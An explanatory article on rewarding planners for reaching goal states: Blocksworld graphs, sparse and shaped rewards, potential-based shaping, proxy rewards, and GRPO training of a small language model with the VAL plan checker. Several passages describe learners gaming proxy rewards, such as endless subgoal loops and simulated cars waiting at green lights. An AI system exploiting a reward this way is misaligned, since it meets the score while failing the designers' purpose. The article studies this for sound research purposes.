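# Rewarding planners for reaching goal states, and testing whether they have overfitted the reward

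## What does it mean to reward a planner for reaching a goal?

In automated planning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a planner is any system that produces a sequence of actions leading from the present situation to a desired one, such as a route for a delivery van, a timetable for a satellite, or the moves that solve a puzzle. For decades nearly all planners were search programs, which try out actions on a formal description of the problem until they find a sequence that works. Language models can now write plans too, as ordinary text, and researchers often train them by reward. The model proposes a plan, which a program or a second model scores, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring plans more likely. How well this works depends on what the score measures.

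### States, actions and plans

*A Survey on Large Language Models for Automated Planning* (Aghzal, Plaku and colleagues, 2025) defines a planning problem by a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function, an initial state and a set of goal states. A state fully describes the situation at one moment. The transition function gives the state that results from taking a given action in a given state.

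Blocksworld, a toy problem that planning researchers have used for decades, illustrates this. The planner has to rearrange blocks on a table into a required arrangement. Each action moves one block onto another block or onto the table, and is legal only if nothing is on top of the block being moved or the block it is placed on. Helmert (2026), in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence*, a lecture course at the University of Basel, lists the 13 possible states for three blocks: all three on the table, six arrangements with one block on another and the third alone, and six towers. In Helmert's sample problem (with letters in place of his numbers), C starts on A, with B alone, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C.

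If each state is a point and each legal move a line between two points, the problem becomes a graph. Here are seven of the 13 states, with every legal move between them:

```
B on C on A
     |
C on A, B alone (start) ----- C on B, A alone
     |                       /
A, B, C all on the table ---<
     |                       \
B on C, A alone ------------- B on A, C alone
     |
A on B on C (goal)
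```

A plan is a path through this graph from the start to a goal state. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) treats Blocksworld the same way in its mathematical analysis. The shortest plan here has three moves: C to the table, B onto C, and A onto B.

Planning researchers call this famous problem Sussman's anomaly because a planner that pursues "A on B" and "B on C" one at a time fails to solve it. A planner that immediately puts B on C reaches the state at the top of the drawing, a tower from which the only legal move leads back to the start.

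A goal condition can describe only part of a state. In *On the complexity of blocks-world planning* (Gupta and Nau, 1992), it is a set of facts that must hold at the end, and any state in which they hold is a goal state. If the condition were only "B on C", three of the 13 states would satisfy it. Gupta and Nau also proved that finding some plan in Blocksworld is easy, since a planner can put every block on the table and then build the towers from the bottom up. Finding the shortest plan is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. A planner rewarded for reaching the goal therefore has a much easier task than one rewarded for finding the shortest plan.

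The graph quickly becomes too large to draw. Helmert gives 73 states for four blocks, 501 for five and nearly 59 million for ten. The count also depends on how one formulates the problem. *Benchmark for Planning and Control with Large Language Model Agents* (2025) uses the common version with a robotic gripper and four actions (pick up, put down, stack, unstack), in which a block can be in the gripper, on the table or on another block. The lecture slides *Exploring and Searching the State Space* (2018) give 22 reachable states for three blocks in a version written in PDDL, a planning language described below. That is nine more than Helmert's 13, because the gripper can hold any one of the three blocks while the other two stand in any of three arrangements.

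A plan is a fixed list of actions. A policy is a rule that picks the next action from the current state. For one goal and three blocks, the policy could be a table with 13 rows, one for each state. The distinction matters when actions can fail. Aghzal and colleagues mention text games in which the command to go down moves the player down only 75% of the time. A fixed list goes wrong after one failure, whereas a policy can choose again from wherever the player is. In larger problems the policy is usually a neural network. When a language model does the planning, the model is the policy. It reads a description of the start and the goal and writes out the actions.

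### Reward, return and discount

Reinforcement learning is the family of methods that improve a policy by trial and error. The usual mathematical frame, as *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents it, is the Markov decision process. It keeps the states and actions of a planning problem, lets transitions be matters of probability, and adds a reward function and a discount factor. The reward is a number that the learner receives after each action. The discount factor, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, sets how much less a later reward counts than an earlier one. The return is the discounted sum of the rewards along the way:

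G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Suppose the move that reaches the goal has a reward of 1, every other move has a reward of 0, and γ is 0.9. The three-move plan above then has a return of 0.9², or 0.81. A plan that first puts B on C, takes it off again and then follows the same three moves has a return of 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. A plan that never reaches the goal has a return of 0. If γ were 1, both plans that reach the goal would have a return of 1.

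During learning, the policy acts, badly at first, and the algorithm compares the returns. It then adjusts the policy to make actions that preceded high returns more probable. This cycle repeats, often many thousands of times. Nobody has to supply a correct plan, but the designer's intention influences the policy only through the reward.

Can a number carry an intention? The textbook of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto answers with what they call the reward hypothesis, the claim that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising an expected sum of rewards. Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, take up the claim for planning and argue that a correct goal always yields a correct reward: pay the learner for stopping in a goal state and for nothing else, and let the discount favour short plans. They are less sanguine about practice. Engineers mostly arrive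 at reward functions by trial and error, and earlier work that they cite found mistakes even in those that reinforcement-learning experts wrote. (Their own user study had a more cheerful result: people without AI expertise specified rewards about as accurately as goals, though they much preferred goals.)

### Where the reward comes from

The strictest source of reward is a checker, a program that executes a plan by exact rules and reports whether it is valid and reaches the goal. In planning, the rules are usually written in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which Drew McDermott and colleagues developed in 1998 so that planners could compete on the same problems. A PDDL task consists of a domain description and a problem description. The domain description contains what all problems of a kind share, mainly the actions, each with preconditions (facts that must hold beforehand)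 and effects (facts that the action makes true or false). The problem description names the objects, the initial state and the goal condition. For example, the precondition for moving block B from the table onto block C is that both blocks are clear. The effects are that "B on C" becomes true, while "B on the table" and "C is clear" become false.

The standard checker for PDDL is VAL. In *The Automatic Validation Tool for PDDL2.1*, Howey and Long (2003) explain that they could write it because the third International Planning Competition had settled what the language meant, and therefore what counted as a valid plan. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2025) explains that VAL takes the domain, the problem and a plan, then tries to execute the actions in order, checking each action's preconditions. If every action succeeds, VAL compares the final state with the goal.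 In the sample problem, "A onto B, then B onto C" fails at the first action because C is still on top of A. "C to the table, then A onto B" executes fully but fails the goal check because B is not on C.

A designer can also write a score by hand. An obvious one for Blocksworld counts how many facts of the goal condition already hold. It is cheap, and it gives the learner something to go on before the first success. For the sample problem, whose goal consists of "A on B" and "B on C", the count compares with the real distance to the goal as follows:

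| State | Goal facts that hold | Fewest moves to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| C on A, B alone (start) | 0 | 3 |
| B on C on A | 1 | 4 |
| All on the table | 0 | 2 |
| B on C, A alone | 1 | 1 |
| A on B on C (goal) | 2 | 0 |

From the start state, only one move raises the count, and it leads away from the goal. A planner that accepted only immediate improvements would make that move and stay there, because the only move out lowers the count again.

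The remaining source is a reward model, a model trained on data to predict reward. In *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, Pisano and Navigli (2026) used a planner that guarantees shortest plans to label about a million single actions across 11 PDDL domains. The labels range from actions that are illegal in the current state, through actions that leave the goal unreachable, to actions on a shortest plan. Pisano and Navigli then trained models to predict those labels from descriptions in ordinary language. Such a model can score text for which nobody has written a PDDL file, and they tested theirs on both mathematical and non-mathematical reasoning. Reward models are also the natural choice where no exact rules exist. Aghzal and colleagues point to language models that judge plans by style and other qualities that are hard to express formally. However, a reward model's output is an estimate,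 and it can be wrong in ways that its makers have not noticed.

### What one can do with the score

Of the uses of a plan's score, only training changes the planner. Each score helps determine the next adjustment to the policy, which can work without the score after training. VAL could always have been used this way, but Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026) observe in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* that most work with language models has used it outside training, to filter out bad plans, guide repairs or clean datasets. They instead used it to train a small language model.

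Ranking leaves the policy unchanged. The planner writes n complete plans for the same problem, the reward model scores them, and the user keeps the highest-scoring one. Researchers call this best-of-n.

A score can also guide a search while the plan is still unfinished. The search program keeps a list of the states it has reached and continues from the one with the best score. The function that scores the states is called a value function, or heuristic. *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (2025) compares this approach with using a policy directly on ten standard domains. A language model writes a small program that either scores states within a search or chooses the actions by itself.

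The same scoring error does different damage in each of these settings. A search over exact rules makes only legal moves and stops only when the goal condition holds, so a poor score mostly wastes time. In best-of-n, a poor score can rank a bad plan first, but only one the planner had already written. Training is more vulnerable because the scores affect which plans the policy writes later. If a flawed plan scores well, the policy makes the same mistake more often, including on new problems.

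### Close is not the same as reachable

Many scores for goal-reaching depend on a measure of distance, and it is easy to choose the wrong one. A robot might be one metre from its goal in a straight line but have to travel about twenty metres to reach it, because there is a wall in between and the nearest gap is ten metres along. If the reward grows as the straight-line distance shrinks, every step towards the gap lowers the reward, and the highest-reward position on the robot's side is right against the wall.

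Proximity is how close two states are by some measure of similarity. Reachability is whether a path leads from one to the other, which Wang and colleagues describe as a directed path in a graph. Reachability can also be graded by how soon, or how reliably, the planner can get there. A state can be very close to another and still be unreachable from it. In Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player can push boxes but not pull them, a box in a corner may be one square from its target and impossible to move there. Researchers call such a position a dead end. Blocksworld has no dead ends, since the planner can undo every move.

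*Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) divides distance-based rewards into spatial and temporal ones. Spatial distance compares two states directly, while temporal distance estimates the number of time steps between them. The temporal estimate usually has to be learned, and the learned function can end up measuring spatial distance instead. *ChronoSRL* (2026), which proposes a training method for simulated robots, tests for this in mazes where a four-legged "ant" walks to a goal. In a maze where the goal lies behind a wall, the learned distance tracked the number of steps the ant still needed. When the researchers left out the loss terms that shape the distance, it partly tracked the straight-line distance to the goal. In the hardest maze, learned distance had a strong rank correlation of 0.93 with the actual number of steps, but the test covered only episodes in which the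 ant reached the goal.

### True reward and proxy reward

The true reward measures what one cares about, which in planning is usually whether the plan really reaches the goal. A proxy reward is what training or search optimises instead. VAL's result is close to the true reward as long as the PDDL files describe the situation correctly. If a file leaves out a wall, VAL will accept a plan that walks a robot into it. The count of goal facts, the straight-line distance and the output of any reward model are proxies.

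A proxy is often the only practical choice, and it can agree with the true reward on nearly every plan its designers looked at. But optimisation selects for the plans with the highest scores, and some of those score highly because of errors in the proxy. Rani and colleagues call an objective misspecified when the best behaviour under it differs from what its author wanted. They add that an objective with too little detail can lead to specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the objective as written but misses its purpose.

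Anyone can count the moves in a three-block problem and see where the proxy reward misleads. With ten blocks, or in a task without exact rules, the people running the training may see only that the proxy reward is rising. It would rise if the policy were reaching the goal more often, but also if the policy were fitting itself to the proxy's errors, which is one of the things researchers mean by overfitting a reward. Planning problems are a good place to tell these two cases apart, because a checker can supply the true reward alongside the proxy.

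## How is reaching a goal turned into a numerical reward?

A checker's verdict becomes a reward once "yes" and "no" are written as numbers. Gehring, Asai and colleagues (2021) describe the two usual ways of doing this in *Reinforcement Learning for Classical Planning*. The learner gets either 1 for reaching a goal state and 0 otherwise, or −1 for every move until it reaches the goal. Both rewards are sparse, meaning that until the learner has reached the goal once, it has no reason to prefer one sequence of actions to another. Designers have therefore tried many formulas that give earlier feedback, and some of these change which plan scores best.

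### Rewards that measure the distance to the goal

Suppose the learner gets 1 for being in a goal state, where the attempt ends, and 0 in every other state. If a plan takes n moves, the 1 arrives after n moves and the discount reduces it to γⁿ, which is the plan's return. Researchers call the return of the best policy from a state that state's optimal value, V*. For a state d moves from the goal, the best policy takes exactly d moves, so

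V* = γ^d

With γ = 0.9, a state three moves away has a value of 0.729, a state one move away has 0.9, and the goal itself has 1. (In the earlier calculation the three-move plan returned 0.81, because the 1 came with the move into the goal, one step sooner. That makes no difference to the order of the plans.)

If the learner instead gets −1 per move, the optimal value is

V* = −(1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^(d−1)) = −(1 − γ^d)/(1 − γ)

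or −2.71 for three moves. Without a discount it would simply be −d.

*Test-Time Graph Search for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Opryshko, Quan and colleagues, 2026) uses these formulas in reverse to calculate distances from values. When the reward is 1 at the goal, the distance is the logarithm of V* to the base γ. A model's learned values can therefore be converted to distances, but the estimates are poor for remote states. With γ = 0.9, an error of 0.01 in the value of a state three moves away changes the inferred distance by about a tenth of a move. A state 40 moves away has a value of only 0.015, so the same error can put the inferred distance anywhere from 35 to 51 moves.

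When actions can fail, the value also mixes speed with reliability. A policy that reaches the goal in three moves 80% of the time, and never reaches it otherwise, has a value of 0.8 × 0.729, or 0.583. A policy that always succeeds in five moves has a value of 0.590. You can't tell from the value alone which policy is unreliable.

Both sparse rewards give short plans a higher return than long ones, but they can differ in how they score failure. Suppose a Sokoban puzzle needs 30 moves and an attempt ends as soon as a box is stuck in a corner. At −1 per move, solving the puzzle returns −9.6, while jamming a box on the first move returns −1, so the learner gets a higher return by failing at once. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that when every move has the same reward, nothing distinguishes a goal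 state from any other state that ends the attempt. If the only reward is 1 at the goal, solving the puzzle returns 0.04 and jamming a box returns 0, so solving it is still slightly better.

A designer can add a large penalty for getting stuck, but Gehring and colleagues dislike picking its size arbitrarily. They still use −1 per move because it encourages exploration. The learner starts with an estimate of 0 for every action. Each action it tries turns out worse than that, so it moves on to untried actions.

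### Counting subgoals

One way to give earlier feedback is to treat each fact in the goal condition as a subgoal and count how many hold. In the sample Blocksworld problem, C starts on A, B is alone, and the goal is A on B on C. Putting B on C immediately raises the count from 0 to 1, but it also increases the distance to the goal from three moves to four, so the optimal value falls from 0.729 to 0.656.

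How much harm this does depends on how the designer turns the count into a reward. Consider three plans:

- The short plan moves C to the table, B onto C, and A onto B.
- The detour puts B on C, takes it off again, and then follows the short plan.
- The endless plan moves C to the table and A onto B, then puts C on top of A and takes it off again for ever. "A on B" stays true throughout, but the planner never reaches the goal.

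With γ = 0.9, their returns are as follows:

| Reward | Short plan | Detour | Endless plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in the goal state | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0 |
| −1 per move | −2.71 | −4.10 | −10 |
| Subgoal count, paid in every state | 2.27 | 2.74 | 8.10 |
| Change in the subgoal count | 1.71 | 1.49 | 0.90 |
| 1 in the goal state, plus potential-based shaping | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0 |

If the planner receives the count as a reward in every state, the endless plan easily scores highest, because reaching the goal ends the attempt and stops the rewards. The detour also scores higher than the short plan because it earns an extra point on the way. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a study of reward functions written by language models, warns that repeated bonuses of this kind can favour long attempts or a delayed finish. A one-time bonus for each milestone cannot keep accumulating, though it can still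 change which plan is best.

Rewarding the change in the count works better, because the learner loses a point whenever it undoes a subgoal. Leaving out that loss can cause serious failures. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a learner for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles (quoted in Klassen's 2016 lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*).

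Without a discount, the changes along a plan add up to the final count minus the initial count, whatever route the planner takes. With a discount, the total also depends on when the changes happen, because a point now is worth more than a point later. With γ = 0.5, putting B on C and stopping there returns 1, while the short plan returns 0.75.

### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of intermediate reward that leaves the best policy unchanged. The designer first chooses a potential Φ, which can be any function that assigns a number to each state, such as the subgoal count. A move from state s to state s′ then earns, on top of its ordinary reward,

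F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is the change in potential, except for the factor γ. To see why that factor matters, add up the extra rewards along a plan that passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, with the usual discount:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)]

The first bracket contributes +γΦ(s₁) and the second −γΦ(s₁), so these cancel. The same happens with Φ(s₂) and every later state except the last. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. What remains is

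shaped return = original return + γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

All plans for the same problem begin in the same state, so subtracting Φ(s₀) lowers every return by the same amount. If the potential is 0 wherever an attempt ends, the other term, γⁿΦ(sₙ), disappears and the order of the plans doesn't change. If an attempt never ends, that term shrinks towards 0 as long as the potential is bounded. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025), which trains a reward model for robot arms, relies on this version of the argument.

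The last row of the table uses the subgoal count as the potential, set to 0 at the goal. Along the short plan, the extra rewards are 0, 0.9 and −1, which discount to 0, 0.81 and −0.81 and sum to 0. Along the detour, they are 0.9, −1, 0, 0.9 and −1, which also sum to 0 after discounting. The planner can still get the misleading 0.9 for putting B on C, but the discounted −1 on the next move cancels it.

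Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Any other kind of added reward, except a rescaling of the original reward, may make a worse policy score highest, and the designer can rule this out only by knowing more about the particular problem.

Müller and Kudenko insist that the potential be 0 at the end of every attempt, including those that a time limit cuts off. Otherwise, a planner can get a higher return by stopping early than by reaching the goal. Suppose a planner may stop at any point, and the designer sets the potential to 0 at the goal but leaves it equal to the count everywhere else. The plan "Put B on C, then stop" now returns 0.9, more than the 0.729 of the plan that solves the problem. A learned potential will not meet this condition automatically, and Bahrpeyma (2026) notes in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the programmer has to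 impose it.

If only the goal earns an ordinary reward and every final potential is 0, all failed attempts have the same return, whether they ended one move from the goal or a hundred. To give stronger guidance, *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2023) keeps the final potential, even though the shaped reward might then have a different best policy from the original reward. It trains two learners on the same experience. One learns from the shaped reward and chooses the actions, while the other learns from the original reward and supplies the final policy.

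### The best policy stays the same, but learning does not

The theorem does not cover how long a learner takes to find the best policy. In the sample problem, shaping by the subgoal count still gives 0.9 for the wrong first move and 0 for the right one, and the learner has to learn from experience that the wrong move leads to a penalty of 1 on the next move.

With a better potential, the planner would not have to look so far ahead. If Φ is the optimal value, the right first move earns 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.729, which is 0, and the wrong one earns 0.9 × 0.656 − 0.729, or about −0.14. Training a planner is only necessary when the optimal values are unknown, so in practice the potential is an estimate.

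Gehring and colleagues derive their potential from heuristics that planning programs compute automatically by solving a simplified version of the problem. A heuristic estimates the number of moves left, h, and the potential is −(1 − γ^h)/(1 − γ), which would be the optimal value if the estimate were right. The learner then only has to learn a correction to the heuristic. They trained it on eight planning domains and tested it on separate problems, using the learned values to guide a search program that could evaluate at most 100,000 states.

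In Blocksworld, the training problems had two to six blocks and the test problems 10 to 50. One heuristic alone solved 126 of the 250 test problems. Values learned without shaping solved 73 on average, and values learned with shaping by that heuristic solved 187. In Logistics, however, training lowered the number of problems solved with the same heuristic from 106 to 54. These scores do not isolate the effect of shaping on learning, because the shaped version also uses the heuristic during the test. The training records are better evidence of that effect. In Blocksworld, the shaped learner reached a goal 527 times on average during training, compared with 362 without shaping.

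A potential can also be based on the values of subgoals instead of a count of them. *Goal-Space Planning with Subgoal Models* (Lo, Roice and colleagues, 2024) gives each subgoal a value that reflects how well the learner can do from there, and derives the potential of other states from the subgoals nearby. In a grid of four rooms, with the four doorways and the goal as subgoals, the learner found the best route much sooner than one without shaping. Very poorly chosen subgoals could make it learn worse.

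Even a perfect potential does not guarantee fast learning. Müller and Kudenko used the optimal value as the potential in a 25-by-25 grid, where the learner estimated the return for each action in each state. When the estimates started all at 1 or all at −1, the learner had still not converged after 100,000 steps. It converged quickly from estimates of 0, though it took longer to become stable.

With this potential, right actions earn 0 and wrong ones slightly less. If a learner starts by estimating every action's value at 1, each action it tries turns out worse than estimated, so it has to try them all. With a starting estimate of −1, a poor action may turn out better than estimated, and the learner may stick with it. The discount can also make progress earn a negative reward. With γ = 0.9 and the number of subgoals reached as the potential, going from ten subgoals to eleven earns 0.9 × 11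 − 10, or −0.1.

### Nine reward designs compared

Shaping can both help and mislead. To test whether it helps on ordinary planning problems, Shuhailo, Ghaffari and colleagues compared nine reward designs in *Understanding Reward Shaping in Planning* (Symposium on Combinatorial Search, SoCS, 2026). Their criterion, which they call the natural order, ranks attempts by the largest number of subgoals that hold at any one moment and breaks ties in favour of the shorter attempt. They first checked whether each design ranks attempts this way, then trained policies with it.

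The network and training settings stayed the same throughout. The training algorithm was PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which keeps each update to the policy small. The problems came from nine domains of the 2023 International Planning Competition. In each domain the policy went through all the problems ten times, with up to 30 seconds for each. The percentages below are averages over the domains and three runs.

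| Design | What the learner is rewarded for | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Potential-based shaping | Final subgoal count, plus shaping by a planning heuristic | 41.6% |
| Terminal reward | Final subgoal count | 40.4% |
| Change in count | Each gain or loss of a subgoal | 39.5% |
| Terminal reward with step cost | Final subgoal count, minus a constant per move | 39.1% |
| Order-preserving decay | Change in count, plus a small term that favours short plans | 38.9% |
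| Change in count with step cost | Change in count, minus a constant per move | 38.6% |
| Maximum so far | Only gains beyond the best count so far | 32.6% |
| Relative improvement | Change in count divided by the current count | 28.1% |
| Direct preference optimisation | Preferring the better of two attempts | 23.5% |

Order-preserving decay was designed specifically to satisfy the natural order, which the other eight designs violate. At move t, counting from 0, it adds δ/(t + 2) − δ/(t + 1) to the change in the count. These terms telescope too, and over n moves they add up to δ/(n + 1) − δ, which decreases slightly with each additional move. As long as δ is smaller than the value of one subgoal, a short plan can never outrank a plan that achieves more, but the design still finished fifth.

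The first six designs are only three percentage points apart, and the choice among them mattered less than the domain. Shaping solved 70% of the Blocksworld problems, against 63% for the terminal reward, but no design solved much more than 5% of the problems in Sokoban. The weak result for relative improvement is less surprising, because the formula is undefined when no subgoal holds, as at the start of the sample problem, and going from one subgoal to two earns nine times as much reward as going from nine to ten. The paper attributes the poor result for direct preference optimisation to the small number of attempts it had to learn from.

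Shaping also tended to produce much longer plans, which is consistent with the theorem. It preserves the best policy of whatever reward the designer adds it to, and here that was the terminal reward, which is the same for a long plan as for a short one unless a discount intervenes. (The study used discount factors of 0.99 and 1.)

Shuhailo and colleagues trained and scored each policy on the same problems because they wanted to compare learning, not performance on unseen problems. A policy could therefore score as well by adapting to those particular problems as by learning to plan. Their terminal reward also gives partial credit for subgoals, so its good result doesn't show that a pass-or-fail reward from a checker would have worked as well. Designers face the same choice between pass-or-fail rewards and partial credit when they use a plan validator to reward a language model.

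### A driving planner that waited at green lights

*CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) found much larger differences when training planners to drive a car along routes of one to two kilometres in the simulator CARLA. It started from a popular reward used by an earlier planner, Roach. That reward adds up separate terms for how close the car's speed, position and orientation are to desired values, which hand-written rules compute at every moment.

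At a red light the desired speed is zero, so a stationary car gets the full speed reward. Traffic lights in CARLA are red most of the time, and some policies learned to sit through the short green phase and wait for the next red. This is the same problem as the endless plan in Blocksworld, because the car is rewarded for every moment it spends in a desirable state. Many training runs eventually got past this, but the finished planners still approached green lights more slowly than usual.

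Jaeger and colleagues replaced the sum with a reward for completing the route:

r = RC × p₁ × p₂ × … − T

RC is the percentage of the route that the car completes in the current time step. Each factor p is 1 in normal driving and drops below 1 for a minor violation such as speeding. A collision or another serious violation ends the attempt, and T is an additional penalty of 1 for collisions and for running a red light. The car gets feedback whenever it moves along the route, much as a planner gets feedback from changes in the subgoal count. But RC measures progress along the road that the car must take, so earning it does not take the car away from the goal. RC adds up to at most 100 over the whole route, and the car earns nothing by waiting.

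They compared the two rewards at two batch sizes, the batch size being the number of time steps that PPO uses for each adjustment. Large batches are attractive because many simulators can then collect data in parallel. The figures are driving scores, which combine route completion with deductions for violations, on a scale up to 100:

| Reward | Batch of 256 | Batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 | 2 |
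| Route completion | 21 | 38 |

With small batches the detailed reward worked better, as one would expect if its hints help a learner get started. With large batches, the policy it produced left the car parked on many routes, since a parked car can have a perfect position and orientation. The paper's hypothesis is that large batches smooth out the adjustments and so make it harder to escape a local optimum, a behaviour that no small change improves even though a better one exists.

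With 300 million time steps and still larger batches, the route-completion planner reached 64, compared with 22 for Roach with its original settings. That comparison is less informative because the amount of data and the settings also differed. A planner with hand-written rules still did best, at 73, partly because it receives details of the test scenarios that no real car would have. All the results come from simulation, and the benchmark allows planners to be trained in the same towns where they are tested.

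The method was later moved to nuPlan, a simulator that replays 15-second stretches of real traffic. The car often finishes its route early there and would get no reward for driving safely afterwards, so the nuPlan reward adds a constant bonus for every moment without a serious violation. Such a bonus could have taught the car to drive slowly in CARLA, but not in nuPlan, where the simulation stops after 15 seconds regardless of the car's speed.

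## What happens when a language model is trained to plan with a goal-reaching reward?

The driving planners had to learn everything from their reward, but a language model can already write plausible plans, so it only has to learn from the reward how to make them valid. Belcamino and colleagues tested this by training a small language model with a reward based on VAL's verdict on its plans. The trained model wrote valid plans for nearly 80% of new problems in the ten domains it had trained on, but for none of the problems in two other domains.

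### Three plans for every problem

Belcamino and colleagues used Qwen-3-1.7B, an open language model with 1.7 billion parameters. They generated 4,000 problems in each of ten domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition and ran a conventional planning program to get a reference plan for each problem.

In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, the model read a PDDL domain and problem and learned to reproduce the reference plan one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. After one epoch, or pass through the training data, 51.9% of its plans were valid. Without this stage, the model would have succeeded too rarely to learn much from rewards.

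In the second stage, the model wrote three plans for each problem, choosing tokens partly at random so that the plans could differ. VAL executed each plan, and the result determined the reward:

| VAL's result | Reward |
|---|---|
| Every action executes and the goal holds at the end | 1.0 |
| The plan executes but does not reach the goal | 0.1 |
| An action's precondition does not hold | −0.1 |
| Syntax error or other failure | 0 |

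A valid plan gets a reward of 1 regardless of its length, because the reward has no discount and no penalty per move. Subgoals add no reward, so a plan that achieves nine of ten goal facts gets the same 0.1 as one that achieves none.

### How GRPO compares the plans

The training algorithm was GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation. PPO, the algorithm in the comparison of nine reward designs, trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO does without that network and compares several attempts at the same problem with one another. Liu, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *RoboGPT-R1*, use it to train a planner for household robots and give the formula for a plan's advantage, which measures how much better it did than the rest of its group:

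Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the three plans for a problem earn 1.0, 0.1 and −0.1. The mean is 0.333 and the standard deviation 0.478, so the advantages are:

- valid plan: (1.0 − 0.333) / 0.478 = 1.39
- plan that stops short of the goal: (0.1 − 0.333) / 0.478 = −0.49
- plan with an unmet precondition: (−0.1 − 0.333) / 0.478 = −0.91

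The update makes the first plan more probable and the other two less so. To keep it from overshooting, GRPO borrows a device from PPO. Let ρ be the plan's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote it. The algorithm maximises the average over the group of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A) − β·KL

where "clip" means that ρ counts as at most 1 + ε and at least 1 − ε. If ε is 0.2, the valid plan contributes 1.39 at the start and 1.67 once its probability has risen by 20%. Raising it further gains nothing in that round. The last term is a penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's output distribution has moved from that of the initial policy, and β sets its weight.

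If all three plans fail on an unmet precondition, each earns −0.1, which is also the mean, so every advantage is zero and the reward does not update the model. The same happens when all three plans are valid. With a simple pass-or-fail reward, three plans would include both a pass and a failure 75% of the time on a problem the model solves half the time, but only 14% of the time on one it solves 5% of the time.

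The small rewards for partial success help here because they create differences within groups where every plan fails. But dividing by the standard deviation magnifies those differences. If three failed plans get rewards of 0.1, −0.1 and −0.1, their advantages are 1.41, −0.71 and −0.71. The best of them is reinforced slightly more strongly than the valid plan was in the earlier example.

This matters for an oddity in the reward scale, which ranks a syntax error (0) above a well-formed plan with an unmet precondition (−0.1). One would normally want the opposite order, since the well-formed plan is closer to being usable. In a group with one syntax error and two unmet preconditions, the syntax error has an advantage of 1.41. It probably did little harm in this case, because the model kept writing correct syntax even in unfamiliar domains. (Another oddity is that the paper lists the number of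 candidate tokens for sampling as 1. Taken literally, that would make all three plans identical and leave the model with nothing to learn, so the setting was presumably a misprint or had no effect.)

### Known and unseen domains

Belcamino and colleagues compared the reward-trained model with three others that had only supervised training, for three epochs each. One used ordinary PDDL. Another saw arbitrary codes in place of all names, and a third wrote plans in a more compact format. The reward-trained model also used the compact format and had one supervised epoch followed by one epoch of GRPO. The table gives the percentage of valid plans on problems held out from training, overall and in four of the ten known domains:

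| Model | All ten known domains | Blocksworld | Maintenance | Parking | Satellite | Two unseen domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised baseline | 82.9 | 90 | 98 | 56 | 16 | 0 |
| Renamed symbols | 71.4 | 100 | 0 | 45 | 13 | 0 |
| Compact plans | 72.2 | 4 | 99 | 62 | 16 | 0 |
| Compact plans, then VAL reward | 78.1 | 92 | 98 | 14 | 34 | 0 |

Training with the reward raised the share of valid plans from 51.9% to 80.1% in half an epoch, with no further gain in the second half. It saved no time over supervised training, since an epoch of GRPO took about five times as long as a supervised one. Its practical benefit is that it needs no reference plans after the warm start, and checking a plan takes much less computation than finding one.

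The gains were uneven. Parking reached only 14%, slightly above the supervised baseline's 10% after its first epoch. Satellite started out just as badly but rose to 34%, so rare early successes may not explain Parking's low score. The recovery in Blocksworld from 4% to 92% is also less impressive than it looks, because the 4% may have been a temporary dip. The supervised baseline's scores there also fluctuated, from 96% after the first epoch to 50% after the second and 90% after the third. Belcamino and colleagues ran each configuration only once.

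All four models failed on all 500 problems from the unseen domains, Rover and Briefcase, which puts the true success rate of each below about 1%. The plans mostly had correct syntax and respected preconditions, but they went in circles or wandered without getting closer to the goal. The baseline wandered too, although it had never received the reward, so the reward alone doesn't explain the wandering, even though it gives such plans 0.1.

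Results from one small model on two domains can't show whether language models can learn to plan in general. Belcamino and colleagues suggest that ten training domains may be too few. Still, the reward didn't improve transfer in this experiment, even though it came from a checker and was close to the true reward.

### Renaming the symbols

The model with renamed symbols tests whether planning depends partly on names such as "drive" or "truck". A program replaced the name of every action, predicate and object with a code such as a_0, p_3 or o_7. The codes were consistent within a problem but changed between problems. The renaming left each problem's graph of states and moves unchanged.

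The share of valid plans fell by 11.5 percentage points, which Belcamino and colleagues take as evidence that the model relies on the names. However, nearly all of the fall comes from Maintenance, where the share dropped from 98% to 0%. Over the other nine domains the average fell only from 81% to 79%, and in Blocksworld the share rose. The model had also trained on renamed problems, in steadily growing proportion. The test therefore measures whether a model can learn to plan without meaningful names, and in nine of the ten domains it largely could. Testing the baseline on renamed problems would have shown more directly whether it depended on the names.

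Even for Maintenance, it is unclear what went wrong, because the renaming removed the meanings of the words and also prevented the model from recognising the same action across problems.

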